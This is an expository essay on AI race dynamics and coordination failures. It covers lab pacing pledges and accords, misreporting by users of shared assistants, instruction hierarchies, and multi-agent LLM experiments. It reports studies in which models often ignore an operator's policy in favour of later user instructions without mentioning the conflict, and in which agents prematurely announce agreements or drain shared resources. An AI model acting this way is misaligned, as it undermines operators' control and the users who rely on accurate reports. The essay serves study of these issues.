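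Anthropic says that if all developers joined a credible safety regime, each could meet the required security standard with less effort, because it would not have to guard against theft by the others.

In its explanation, Google DeepMind does not say how it would respond to a careless rival. It published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that version, finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This matters to competitors because Anthropic has promised to match careful rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, and a company's judgement of itself is weak evidence.

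### Attempts to change the race in 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

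The employees' statement mainly provides information. Staff at competing companies now know that many of their counterparts share their fears, and everyone knows that the others know it. This helps only to a limited extent in an assurance game, because employees cannot commit their employers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count by which the signatories made up about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, but Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing, which matters a great deal if the other developers will slow down only when everyone does.

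Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says that everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. Both statements are also true of an assurance game, so they do not show whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the statement. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

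1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Outside evaluators provide information, which helps most when companies would hold back if they could be sure of detecting cheating by the others. In an agreement among companies, each makes a promise that depends on the others' promises. Such promises can be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the government would have to enforce the agreement. Nobody could enforce an agreement between countries in the same way, so it matters more that they can check on each other.

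On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which offers assurance but no enforcement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

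None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. The auditors report to the audited company's own directors, so competitors may learn little from them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That might be enough for companies that want to be careful as long as the others are, but the accord creates no penalty, so it would do little to restrain a company that gains by breaking its word. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

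### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The delay is a more credible assurance to competitors than a statement because Anthropic gives something up by waiting. It might persuade them to hold back too in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would use the time to catch up.

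The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay directly postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect, but even an effect several times larger would be only a week or two. The delay is therefore valuable mainly if competitors respond to it.

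Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland reports how much each wait would delay two milestones if developers kept to it as AI progress accelerated.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
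|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. This conditional strategy starts with cooperation and makes most sense if China would also prefer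 a mutual slowdown to a race.

Amodei rejects a pause. Lifland reads him as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small, though he admits that Amodei does not say so. Agreement with other governments is one of Amodei's three steps, and in November he praised a new hotline on which the United States and China can report incidents. The two disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. American companies may be able to gain an extra year or two by agreeing among themselves, and Amodei hopes that much time is enough. If the work takes much longer, an agreement that leaves out China will not provide enough time.

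### Who checks, and what may competitors agree?

Embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where some supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. Amodei wants the evaluators at AI companies to check whether each company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. In November he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Their access could provide the early warning that pacing can depend on in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

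Evaluators at one company inform everyone except that company. When Anthropic lets them in, its rivals get better evidence about Anthropic. Anthropic needs evidence about its rivals for its own conditional promises, but it will get that only if they let evaluators in too.

Even with full access, evaluators may disagree about what they see. Anthropic has promised to match competitors that can make a strong argument for their safety, but it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it had struggled to judge its own models. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available.

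An agreement may be easier to keep if it limits something that evaluators can count. The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants to measure progress partly by how well models predict text, and that it has published its own scores over time. OpenAI has left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check.

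Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to hold back better products could look like one. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, also named antitrust law as a difficulty. The law has a good purpose, since sellers who agree to hold back usually harm their customers. A pacing agreement is an exception only if the danger it averts outweighs what customers lose, and the companies are poorly placed to judge that.

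In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) nevertheless called in September for the labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent verification. These state lawmakers said they could not count on governments to move as fast as AI. But their statement does not protect companies from federal competition law. A law limiting the pace of AI development would, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. Clauses like Anthropic's partly avoid this problem because each company acts alone on what it can observe, although competition authorities may still be suspicious of announcements that invite rivals to follow.

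### A race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. The job market thus creates strategic complementarity, and he thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

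Some evidence besides Amodei's own account supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish frameworks.

These successes involved practices that a company could adopt at a reasonable cost. Anthropic found its existing safeguards affordable, but moved the most demanding security measures into its recommendations for the industry because it could not promise to meet them alone. Its pledge to copy others' better precautions applies only when the cost is comparable. Recruits and customers may reward a company for publishing a risk report, but it is less clear that they would reward it for being six months behind its competitors. The race to the top may therefore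 work well for spreading inexpensive precautions but poorly for slowing everyone down. Amodei seems to partly agree, since he now wants legislation as well.

He also acknowledges that staying ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field. Whether the influence is worth the extra speed is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how fast the other companies would have gone without Anthropic.

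### Trapped or willing?

A company that wants to race and one that races only because its rivals do can both say that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. This excuse is weaker if companies overestimate the gains from racing, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests. Anthropic's critics can also point out that it dropped its commitment before the situation it feared had arisen.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but they wrote in early 2026 that if only strong regulation can solve it, Anthropic should do more to campaign for such regulation. Amodei's November essay partly answers this criticism by proposing mandatory testing, a speed limit, and a government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports combining collective action among labs with government measures to change their incentives.

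What a company does, and which rules it supports, can help to show which game it is in.

| The company's situation | Slows down while rivals race? | Slows down if sure that rivals will? | Wants a rule that binds everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution pays whatever rivals do | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Assurance game | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No | Yes |
| It prefers that everyone races | No | No | No |

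Both leading companies have briefly slowed down on their own. Anthropic delayed its pretraining, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says hurt its competitive position. Competition therefore does not rule out every pause, but these examples are much weaker evidence about a long slowdown, because a company may have purely selfish reasons to spend a few weeks fixing its own security.

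Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His other reasons are that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes developers can build it safely. Those would still apply if every rival agreed to stop, so Anthropic is at least partly choosing to continue. He says he does want a slower pace, so competition is a more plausible explanation if Anthropic fails to slow down.

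A company's support for binding rules is good evidence of its intentions only when that support requires a sacrifice. A company can safely praise a law that has little chance of passing, and the leading company may welcome one that keeps competitors behind it. Lobbying records on particular bills would be better evidence than essays, as would a company's willingness to let evaluators publish how fast its AI development is progressing.

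Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead could provide the most direct test of whether competition is what keeps a developer from slowing down. If the company were clearly ahead with a highly capable model and still did not delay to contain the risk, it could not blame its rivals. But the promise no longer applies once Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, so outsiders would need to know how far behind the other companies were.

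## Do conflicting demands on one AI have the same structure?

One AI system can decide for everyone who shares it, whereas nobody can choose for all the rival AI companies at once. But the people sharing a system may still want incompatible things, exaggerate to get their way, or all fail to ask for something they all want. Only the last of these is a coordination failure, and the three problems have different remedies.

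### Incompatible wishes

Suppose Ann and Ben share an AI assistant that has time for one more job before a deadline. Ann wants it to check the accounts, and Ben wants it to finish the slides. As with the two file formats, neither outcome is a coordination failure, and more trust between Ann and Ben would not help. They need a rule about whose request comes first, such as seniority or taking turns.

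LaCroix treats such conflicts as a matter of governance, in which institutions must decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people concerned negotiate, instead of maximising a combined measure of their preferences. They object to the combined measure partly because it gives people a reason to misstate what they want. People can overstate their demands in a negotiation too, although they probably gain less if they agree on the norm before they know which requests will come up.

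### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose three users share an AI assistant that writes reports for all of them, with a level of detail from 0 to 10. Ann wants 2, Ben wants 6 and Dana wants 7, and each wants the level to be as close as possible to their own number. The assistant averages their requests.

| | Ann | Ben | Dana | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest requests** | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
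| **Requests in equilibrium** | 0 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

If all three are honest, Dana can bring the result closer to 7 by asking for 10. Ann can pull it back by asking for 0, and Ben can then get exactly 6 by asking for 8. At that point Ann wants a lower result but cannot ask for less than 0, Dana wants a higher one but cannot ask for more than 10, and Ben has what he wants.

No other average is stable. If the average were above 6, Ann and Ben would both go down to 0, bringing it to at most 3⅓. If it were below 6, Ben and Dana would both go up to 10, bringing it to at least 6⅔.

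The users cannot be in a coordination failure, because there is only one equilibrium. They are not in a prisoner's dilemma either, because they would not all prefer honesty, since the move from 5 to 6 helps Ben and Dana and hurts Ann. But the AI now has false information about what all three want. If it used their requests to set the level of detail in each person's private reports, it would give Ann 0, Ben 8 and Dana 10, and all three would be worse off than if they had told the truth.

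If the AI takes the median, the middle of the three requests, nobody has a reason to exaggerate. When all three users are honest, the result is 6, which is Ben's favourite. Ann can change it only by asking for more than 6, which moves the result further from the 2 she wants. Dana can change it only by asking for less than 6, which moves it further from her favourite too. Each user does at least as well by being honest, whatever the others ask for.

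Both rules lead to 6 only because Ben's wish is near the middle of the scale. If the users wanted 2, 9 and 10, the average of their strategic requests would be 6⅔ and the median would be 9.

The median also creates bad equilibria. If all three users asked for 10, none could change the result alone, though all would prefer 6. This meets the strict definition of a coordination failure, but it is hard to see why users would end up there when they lose nothing by answering honestly.

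### Why the median is not a general cure

The median works here because the options lie on a line and each user prefers results nearer to their favourite. Without a restriction like this, it is much harder to find a rule that gives users no reason to misreport their preferences.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game, in which a robot learns what one person wants, to a robot that serves several people. A single person wants the robot to learn their true preferences. With several people, the robot tries to maximise their combined welfare, but each person cares about their own and so may gain by misleading it.

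The impossibility result comes from a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Suppose people care much less about what happens while they teach the robot than about what it does afterwards. Then only two kinds of non-random rule for combining their demonstrations give everyone a best strategy that does not depend on what the others do. One kind limits the robot to two courses of action, and the other lets one person decide.

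Fickinger and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned from the routes two people took around a small grid. The person they studied did best by taking her honest route when the two people wanted similar things, but a misleading route worked better for her when their goals had nothing in common.

People have less reason to mislead a robot if they teach it by doing work that also benefits them, because a false demonstration means doing the wrong work. In a follow-up of the same name, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) used this to design a rule under which honesty is everyone's best strategy, even though no one person decides and the robot has more than two options. But people give up almost nothing by typing an exaggerated request into a chat window, so this remedy would do little for Ann, Ben and Dana.

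### Training from people's ratings

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method for combining people's preferences. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gains control by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

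Raters can also manipulate *Borda counting*, a voting rule in which an option earns points for every rival it beats. A rater who likes X best and Y second can help X by pretending Y is the worst option. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), ordinary training from comparisons can amount to Borda counting.

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with *k* raters and no restriction on their preferences, a strategyproof method can achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters. The reason is again Gibbard's theorem, since one rater may decide everything or the method may consider only two options, both of them poor.

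The paper's own method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and then chooses cautiously because the estimates are uncertain. It is approximately strategyproof, and the upper bound on what a rater can gain by lying halves when each rater supplies four times as many comparisons. But the method assumes that developers can adjust every feature separately, which is hard for features such as thoroughness and brevity.

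Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe misreporting as an externality, because people who distort the result in their own favour ignore the harm to others. They show that two simple rules are strategyproof if people's welfare adds up across the questions the system will face. One takes a separate vote on each question, and the other picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences throughout. Voting works because each question has two possible answers and a vote records only which one a person prefers, so people cannot exaggerate how much they care. But voting therefore also ignores real differences in how much they care, so an answer that benefits two people by 1 each and harms a third by 10 still wins.

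Questions of fact allow a better solution, because the developer can check the answers later. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) study a system where people report on things like traffic jams, and those who turn out to be right get more weight. They prove that this makes honesty worthwhile. When the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, the total loss compared with relying on the most accurate person grows only about tenfold. With the median it can grow a hundredfold, because the median ignores who has been accurate in the past. The developer can't check preferences in this way, such as whether Ann really wanted 2.

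This is mostly theory. Hao and Duan cite evidence that online workers lie about their experience or equipment to get better-paid tasks, but that is very different from steering a model. Raters also need some idea of how a company combines their answers to exploit its method.

### When nobody asks

Suppose Ann and Ben's assistant could switch to a better workflow, which would be worth 3 to each. It switches only if both ask, and the time and effort of asking reduce the asker's payoff by 1.

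| | Ben asks | Ben stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann asks** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Ann stays silent** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben asks, Ann gets 2 by asking and 0 by staying silent. If he stays silent, she loses 1 by asking. Both asking and neither asking are therefore equilibria, and both users prefer the one where they both ask. This is an assurance game, and mutual silence is a coordination failure in the strict sense, even though one AI serves both users and they want the same thing. Ann should ask if she thinks the probability that Ben will ask is greater than one-third.

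The assistant controls the workflow, but it does not control the requests or know what the change is worth. If it knew that both users would gain 3, it could switch without waiting for either. Without that knowledge, a different rule can still remove the bad equilibrium.

| When the AI switches | Equilibria, ignoring random choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both users ask | Both ask, or neither does | 2 each, or 0 each |
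| At least one user asks | Exactly one asks | 2 for the one who asks, 3 for the other |
| Nobody objects (objecting costs 1) | Nobody objects | 3 each |

When one request is enough, the users may disagree about who should make it, but they will not both end up staying silent. Switching unless somebody objects works best here, since nobody has to spend any effort. But a user who would lose 0.5 from some other change would let it through, because the effort of objecting would outweigh that loss. The original rule can also work if Ben is told when Ann has asked. Ben then gains 2 by asking too, and Ann can foresee this, so she asks first.

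An operator who notices that an assistant faces conflicting demands may be able to fix the problem by adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions. Rival companies have no shared system whose rules somebody could rewrite in this way.

### Common agency

Economists call it *common agency* when several principals try to influence one agent. The general theory comes from *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), whose examples include manufacturers who choose the same sales agent and governments at different levels that tax the same firm. Each principal offers payments that depend on the results, and the agent responds to the total by choosing an action the principals cannot see.

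In equilibrium, the principals' combined payments bring about the agent's action as cheaply as possible, because otherwise any one principal could adjust the total and keep the saving. The action itself may still be a poor one. If cooperating principals could get the ideal action at the ideal cost, principals acting separately can too. But if the agent's hidden choices would cause losses even with full cooperation, acting separately generally adds to those losses.

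A footnote in the paper describes a possible coordination failure. There is always an equilibrium in which the agent does no work, because if all but one of the principals offer very little, the last has no reason to offer more. For example, suppose a human contractor sets up Ann and Ben's new workflow, which costs him 4 and is again worth 3 to each of them. If Ann and Ben each offer 2, he does the work and they each gain 1. If they both offer nothing, neither can gain by paying the whole 4 alone.

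A companion paper, *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), shows that the result is efficient in certain equilibria, called "truthful". Martimort and Stole (2025), in *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information*, explain that in these equilibria the difference between a principal's offers for any two actions equals the difference in their value to her. Ann would then offer 3 for the new workflow even if she expected the contractor to refuse, and if Ben made a similar offer, the contractor would accept. This is a reason to ask people what they would pay for options they do not expect to get, but it is not evidence that they would reach the good equilibrium on their own.

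Martimort and Stole find a further loss when the agent has private information. When only the contractor knows his costs, Ann may offer less to reduce his profit, ignoring the risk that Ben will then lose the workflow too. They compare this to the overuse of a common resource.

A faithful AI assistant has no costs or profit of its own, so its users influence it with requests and ratings instead of money. The theory better fits the company that runs the assistant, since the company has costs and its customers can pay for changes. Prat and Rustichini show that games with several principals and several agents, as when each user has a separate AI, have an additional kind of inefficiency that does not arise with only one agent.

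### How current systems rank instructions

The usual way to handle conflicting instructions is to rank them by source. Under the standard *instruction hierarchy*, a system message, normally written by the operator, outranks the user's messages, which outrank text from the AI's tools. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to put system messages first, then the application developer's messages, then the user's.

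Models often ignore the ranking. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but only 23 to 63 per cent of the time when the instructions were in separate messages. When an operator's policy at the start of the conversation conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most cases, though gpt-oss mostly followed the policy when it took an action. The tests did not include the leading commercial models, which may do better.

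The ranking also can't settle a disagreement between Ann and Ben as equals, because both are users. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that chat formats generally have only one role for users, so when they tested 26 models, they had to put several people's requests into that role, with names attached. They gave each simulated person a level of authority and measured how accurately the models carried out the right instructions.

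| Model | Accuracy when requests agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |

Only one of their tasks gave the users equal standing. The AI had to find a meeting time that everyone could attend, and the best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80 per cent of cases. It did better when people gave their full availability at once (85 per cent) than when they revealed only part of it (75 per cent), and models generally succeeded less often with larger groups. Weaker models sometimes announced an agreement before hearing from everyone. These are failures to gather information, and the test measured whether a time suited everyone, so it is little evidence of how models divide gains and losses between equals who want different things.

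### Does a fixed ranking solve these problems?

A ranking that everyone knows and the AI reliably follows settles conflicts. It also removes the reason to exaggerate, because the top user gets her way by telling the truth and the others have no influence. This is the one-person rule that Gibbard's theorem allows, and it can leave the other users far from what they want. If Ann ranked first among the three users with different tastes in reports, the level of detail would be 2, which is four steps from what Ben wants and five from what Dana wants.

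Yang and colleagues say that the fixed hierarchy in their tests is "not a recommendation". They think authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the AI's decisions. Users can contest a decision only if they know there was a conflict. Laddha and colleagues found that no model mentioned the conflict or hedged in more than about 3 per cent of its replies to two competing instructions. If the order of messages determines whose request the AI follows, a user who discovers this has a reason to keep repeating hers.

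The effect of ranking instructions on coordination failures depends on the top-ranked instruction. If Ann's request alone were enough to change the workflow, she would make it, and both users would benefit. But to stop users from overriding one another, an operator may reasonably tell the assistant to change shared settings only when everyone asks. That rule creates the bad equilibrium in the workflow example, and an AI that ranks the operator first will enforce the rule perfectly. Since neither user asks for anything, the operator will find no conflict or refused request in the records.

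An assistant that talks to each user privately could solve this by asking each of them whether they would want the change if the other did, and revealing nothing unless both agreed. This requires it to be both discreet and helpful, which is still difficult for many models. In Yang and colleagues' tests of access to confidential information, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting the information but only 60 for helping people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84 for helpfulness, but its privacy score fell from almost 100 in the first round of conversation to 91 by the tenth.

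## What goes wrong when many AI agents each serve a different user?

When each user has their own AI assistant, the assistants may compete for the same restaurant tables, roads or servers. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027 when three rival AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices because demand looks high. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get a meal, although every system has done its own job well.

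When an AI system holds spare tables so that its user can choose between them later, nobody else can book those tables. This is an externality, because the system counts its own user's gain but not other people's loss. Whether the resulting shortage is a coordination failure depends on what a spare booking costs. Suppose a spare is worth 3 to a user when other systems hold spares too and tables are scarce, and 1 when tables are plentiful. If cancelling is free, every system books spares whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If restaurants charge 2 for an unused table, a spare is worth booking only when the other systems book them too. There are then two equilibria, one where every system books spares and one where none does. The first is a coordination failure if everyone would be better off in the second. If the charge is above 3, only the second equilibrium remains.

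### A new road that slows everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published a famous example of congestion in 1968. In the usual version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The road from Start to A takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes one minute for every hundred drivers. The drivers split equally between the two routes, so every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

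Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time. The road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always quicker than the 45-minute road from Start to B. For the same reason, the road from B to End is always quicker than the 45-minute road from A to End. Every driver therefore goes from Start to A, across the link to B, and on to End. This takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who returned to either old route would need 85.

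A navigation assistant with perfect forecasts can't shorten anyone's journey, because each driver is already on the fastest route given what the others do. Taking the link is fastest whatever the others do, so there is no second equilibrium for the drivers to move to, and this is not a coordination failure. If they all agreed to avoid the link, a driver who broke the agreement would arrive in about 40 minutes instead of 65, so the city has to close the link or charge for it.

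If Clara chose every route to minimise total travel time, she would send 500 drivers across the link and 1,750 along each old route. Those 500 drivers would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, an average of about 64.7. A toll on the link that drivers valued at 22.5 minutes would split them the same way. A navigation company that served all 4,000 drivers could copy Clara's plan, but it would have to give 3,500 of its customers a route that was not the fastest for them.

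### Draining a shared battery

Researchers have begun to test how language models share a resource that takes time to recover. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model each manage one household's electricity for 24 rounds. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has 7.25 left over from the day, so the four together fall 11 kWh short each night. They can draw on a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh. The reserve starts half full and, like a fish stock, refills fastest at that level. Households can help conserve it by switching off some appliances or contributing part of their daytime surplus.

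The prompt told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for the whole group. It did not ask the agents to preserve the reserve, and they could not talk to one another. In the main comparison, the researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, over ten runs for each model and refill speed.

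| Model | Refills by up to 13.75 kWh a round | Up to 11 kWh | Up to 10 kWh | Up to 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

At the slowest speed, the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. Households then had to use the public grid, and at least 93 per cent of that grid power came in the second half of the run. By protecting their early supply, the agents had left themselves with less later.

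Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a coordination failure, but it may not be one in the strict sense. They also calculated an approximate equilibrium for self-interested households. In that equilibrium, households that value service in the next round at 95 per cent of service now preserve the reserve without any agreement. At 90 per cent, they drain it about as badly as the models did, although a planner with the same impatience would preserve it. The models therefore behaved like impatient users, and the researchers acknowledge that poor planning could explain the result as well as a failure to coordinate. Letting one model run all four households would help test this. If that model also drained the reserve, poor planning would be the cause, because it would have nobody to coordinate with.

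### Fisheries, votes and imitation

Most such experiments build on GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource such as a fishery. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim and found that only the most powerful models of the time ever sustained the resource, and that even the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. Communication between the agents was key to success. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to agents reasoning poorly about the long-term effects of harvesting, and cites later work in which agents did better when they explicitly considered the future. So poor planning seems to have been much of the problem in GovSim too.

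*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents that share a fishery govern themselves. They discuss possible rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Voting against these rules was not simply a mistake, because some would have expelled members, and in the harshest setting fishing alone could not support all five agents. Still, giving agents the power to punish one another does not ensure that they will use it.

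Users also choose which assistant to run and what to tell it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games as short programs, half of them selfish and half public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone whose assistant earned more. The table shows the users' eventual total payoff on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best).

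| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster if at least half contribute | 57 | 23 |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91 | 15 |

The disaster game can produce a coordination failure in the strict sense. In each round, a player can keep 1 or contribute it, and everyone gets 2 if at least half contribute. If nobody contributes, each player gets 1 and cannot gain by contributing alone. If exactly half contribute, contributors get 2 and the others, who also keep their 1, get 3. A contributor who stopped would drop the group below the threshold and get only 1. Both outcomes are equilibria, and everyone prefers the second. In groups of 64, the users ended up almost exactly as badly off as if nobody had contributed, which would score about 24 on the table's scale.

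Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation survives better in small groups because some contain only cooperative assistants, which earn a lot and so get copied by other users. This requires users to compare results across groups. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a similar game and found that when players compare themselves only with others in their own group, imitation favours whichever model contributes least. Groups then reach the target less often than they would with randomly chosen models. In larger populations, and at moderate or high risk, imitation instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose copies together reached the best possible outcome.

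### Games with a better equilibrium

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which two agents face an assurance problem when the deduction for helping is small. Each agent can earn 0.35 from its own task, or take the deduction to find out which of the other's options is dangerous and post a warning. An agent that gets no warning tends to pick the dangerous option because it looks best. If the deduction is 0.10, the payoffs are as follows.

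| | B helps | B does its own task |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **A does its own task** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Both helping and neither helping are equilibria, but an agent should help only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the other will. When the cost of helping is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.30, both agents do better if neither helps.

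GPT-5.6 Sol helped 99 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.15 and 70 per cent at 0.30. Claude Opus 4.8 always helped when helping was free and helped 46 per cent of the time at 0.30. Someone choosing for both agents would stop helping at 0.30, so these two models came closer to Clara's choice than to that of two self-interested players. Claude Fable 5 helped only 56 per cent of the time when helping was free and 6 per cent at a cost of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded.

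In another test, Malenfant paired the models with a scripted partner that always did its part. Fable helped in 98 per cent of the decisions where it would have earned more by refusing. In the earlier test, it may have lacked confidence in its partner rather than willingness to help, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

Even a small model can reach the good equilibrium if it tends to cooperate. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played a stag hunt that succeeded only if all ten cooperated. They cooperated regardless of how much each could see of the others' past choices. Information mattered more in games where private and shared interests conflicted. When the agents could pay into a shared fund, the group did best when no agent could see the others' choices, because agents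 that could see more imitated free-riders. An operator who makes everything visible to build trust may therefore spread free-riding.

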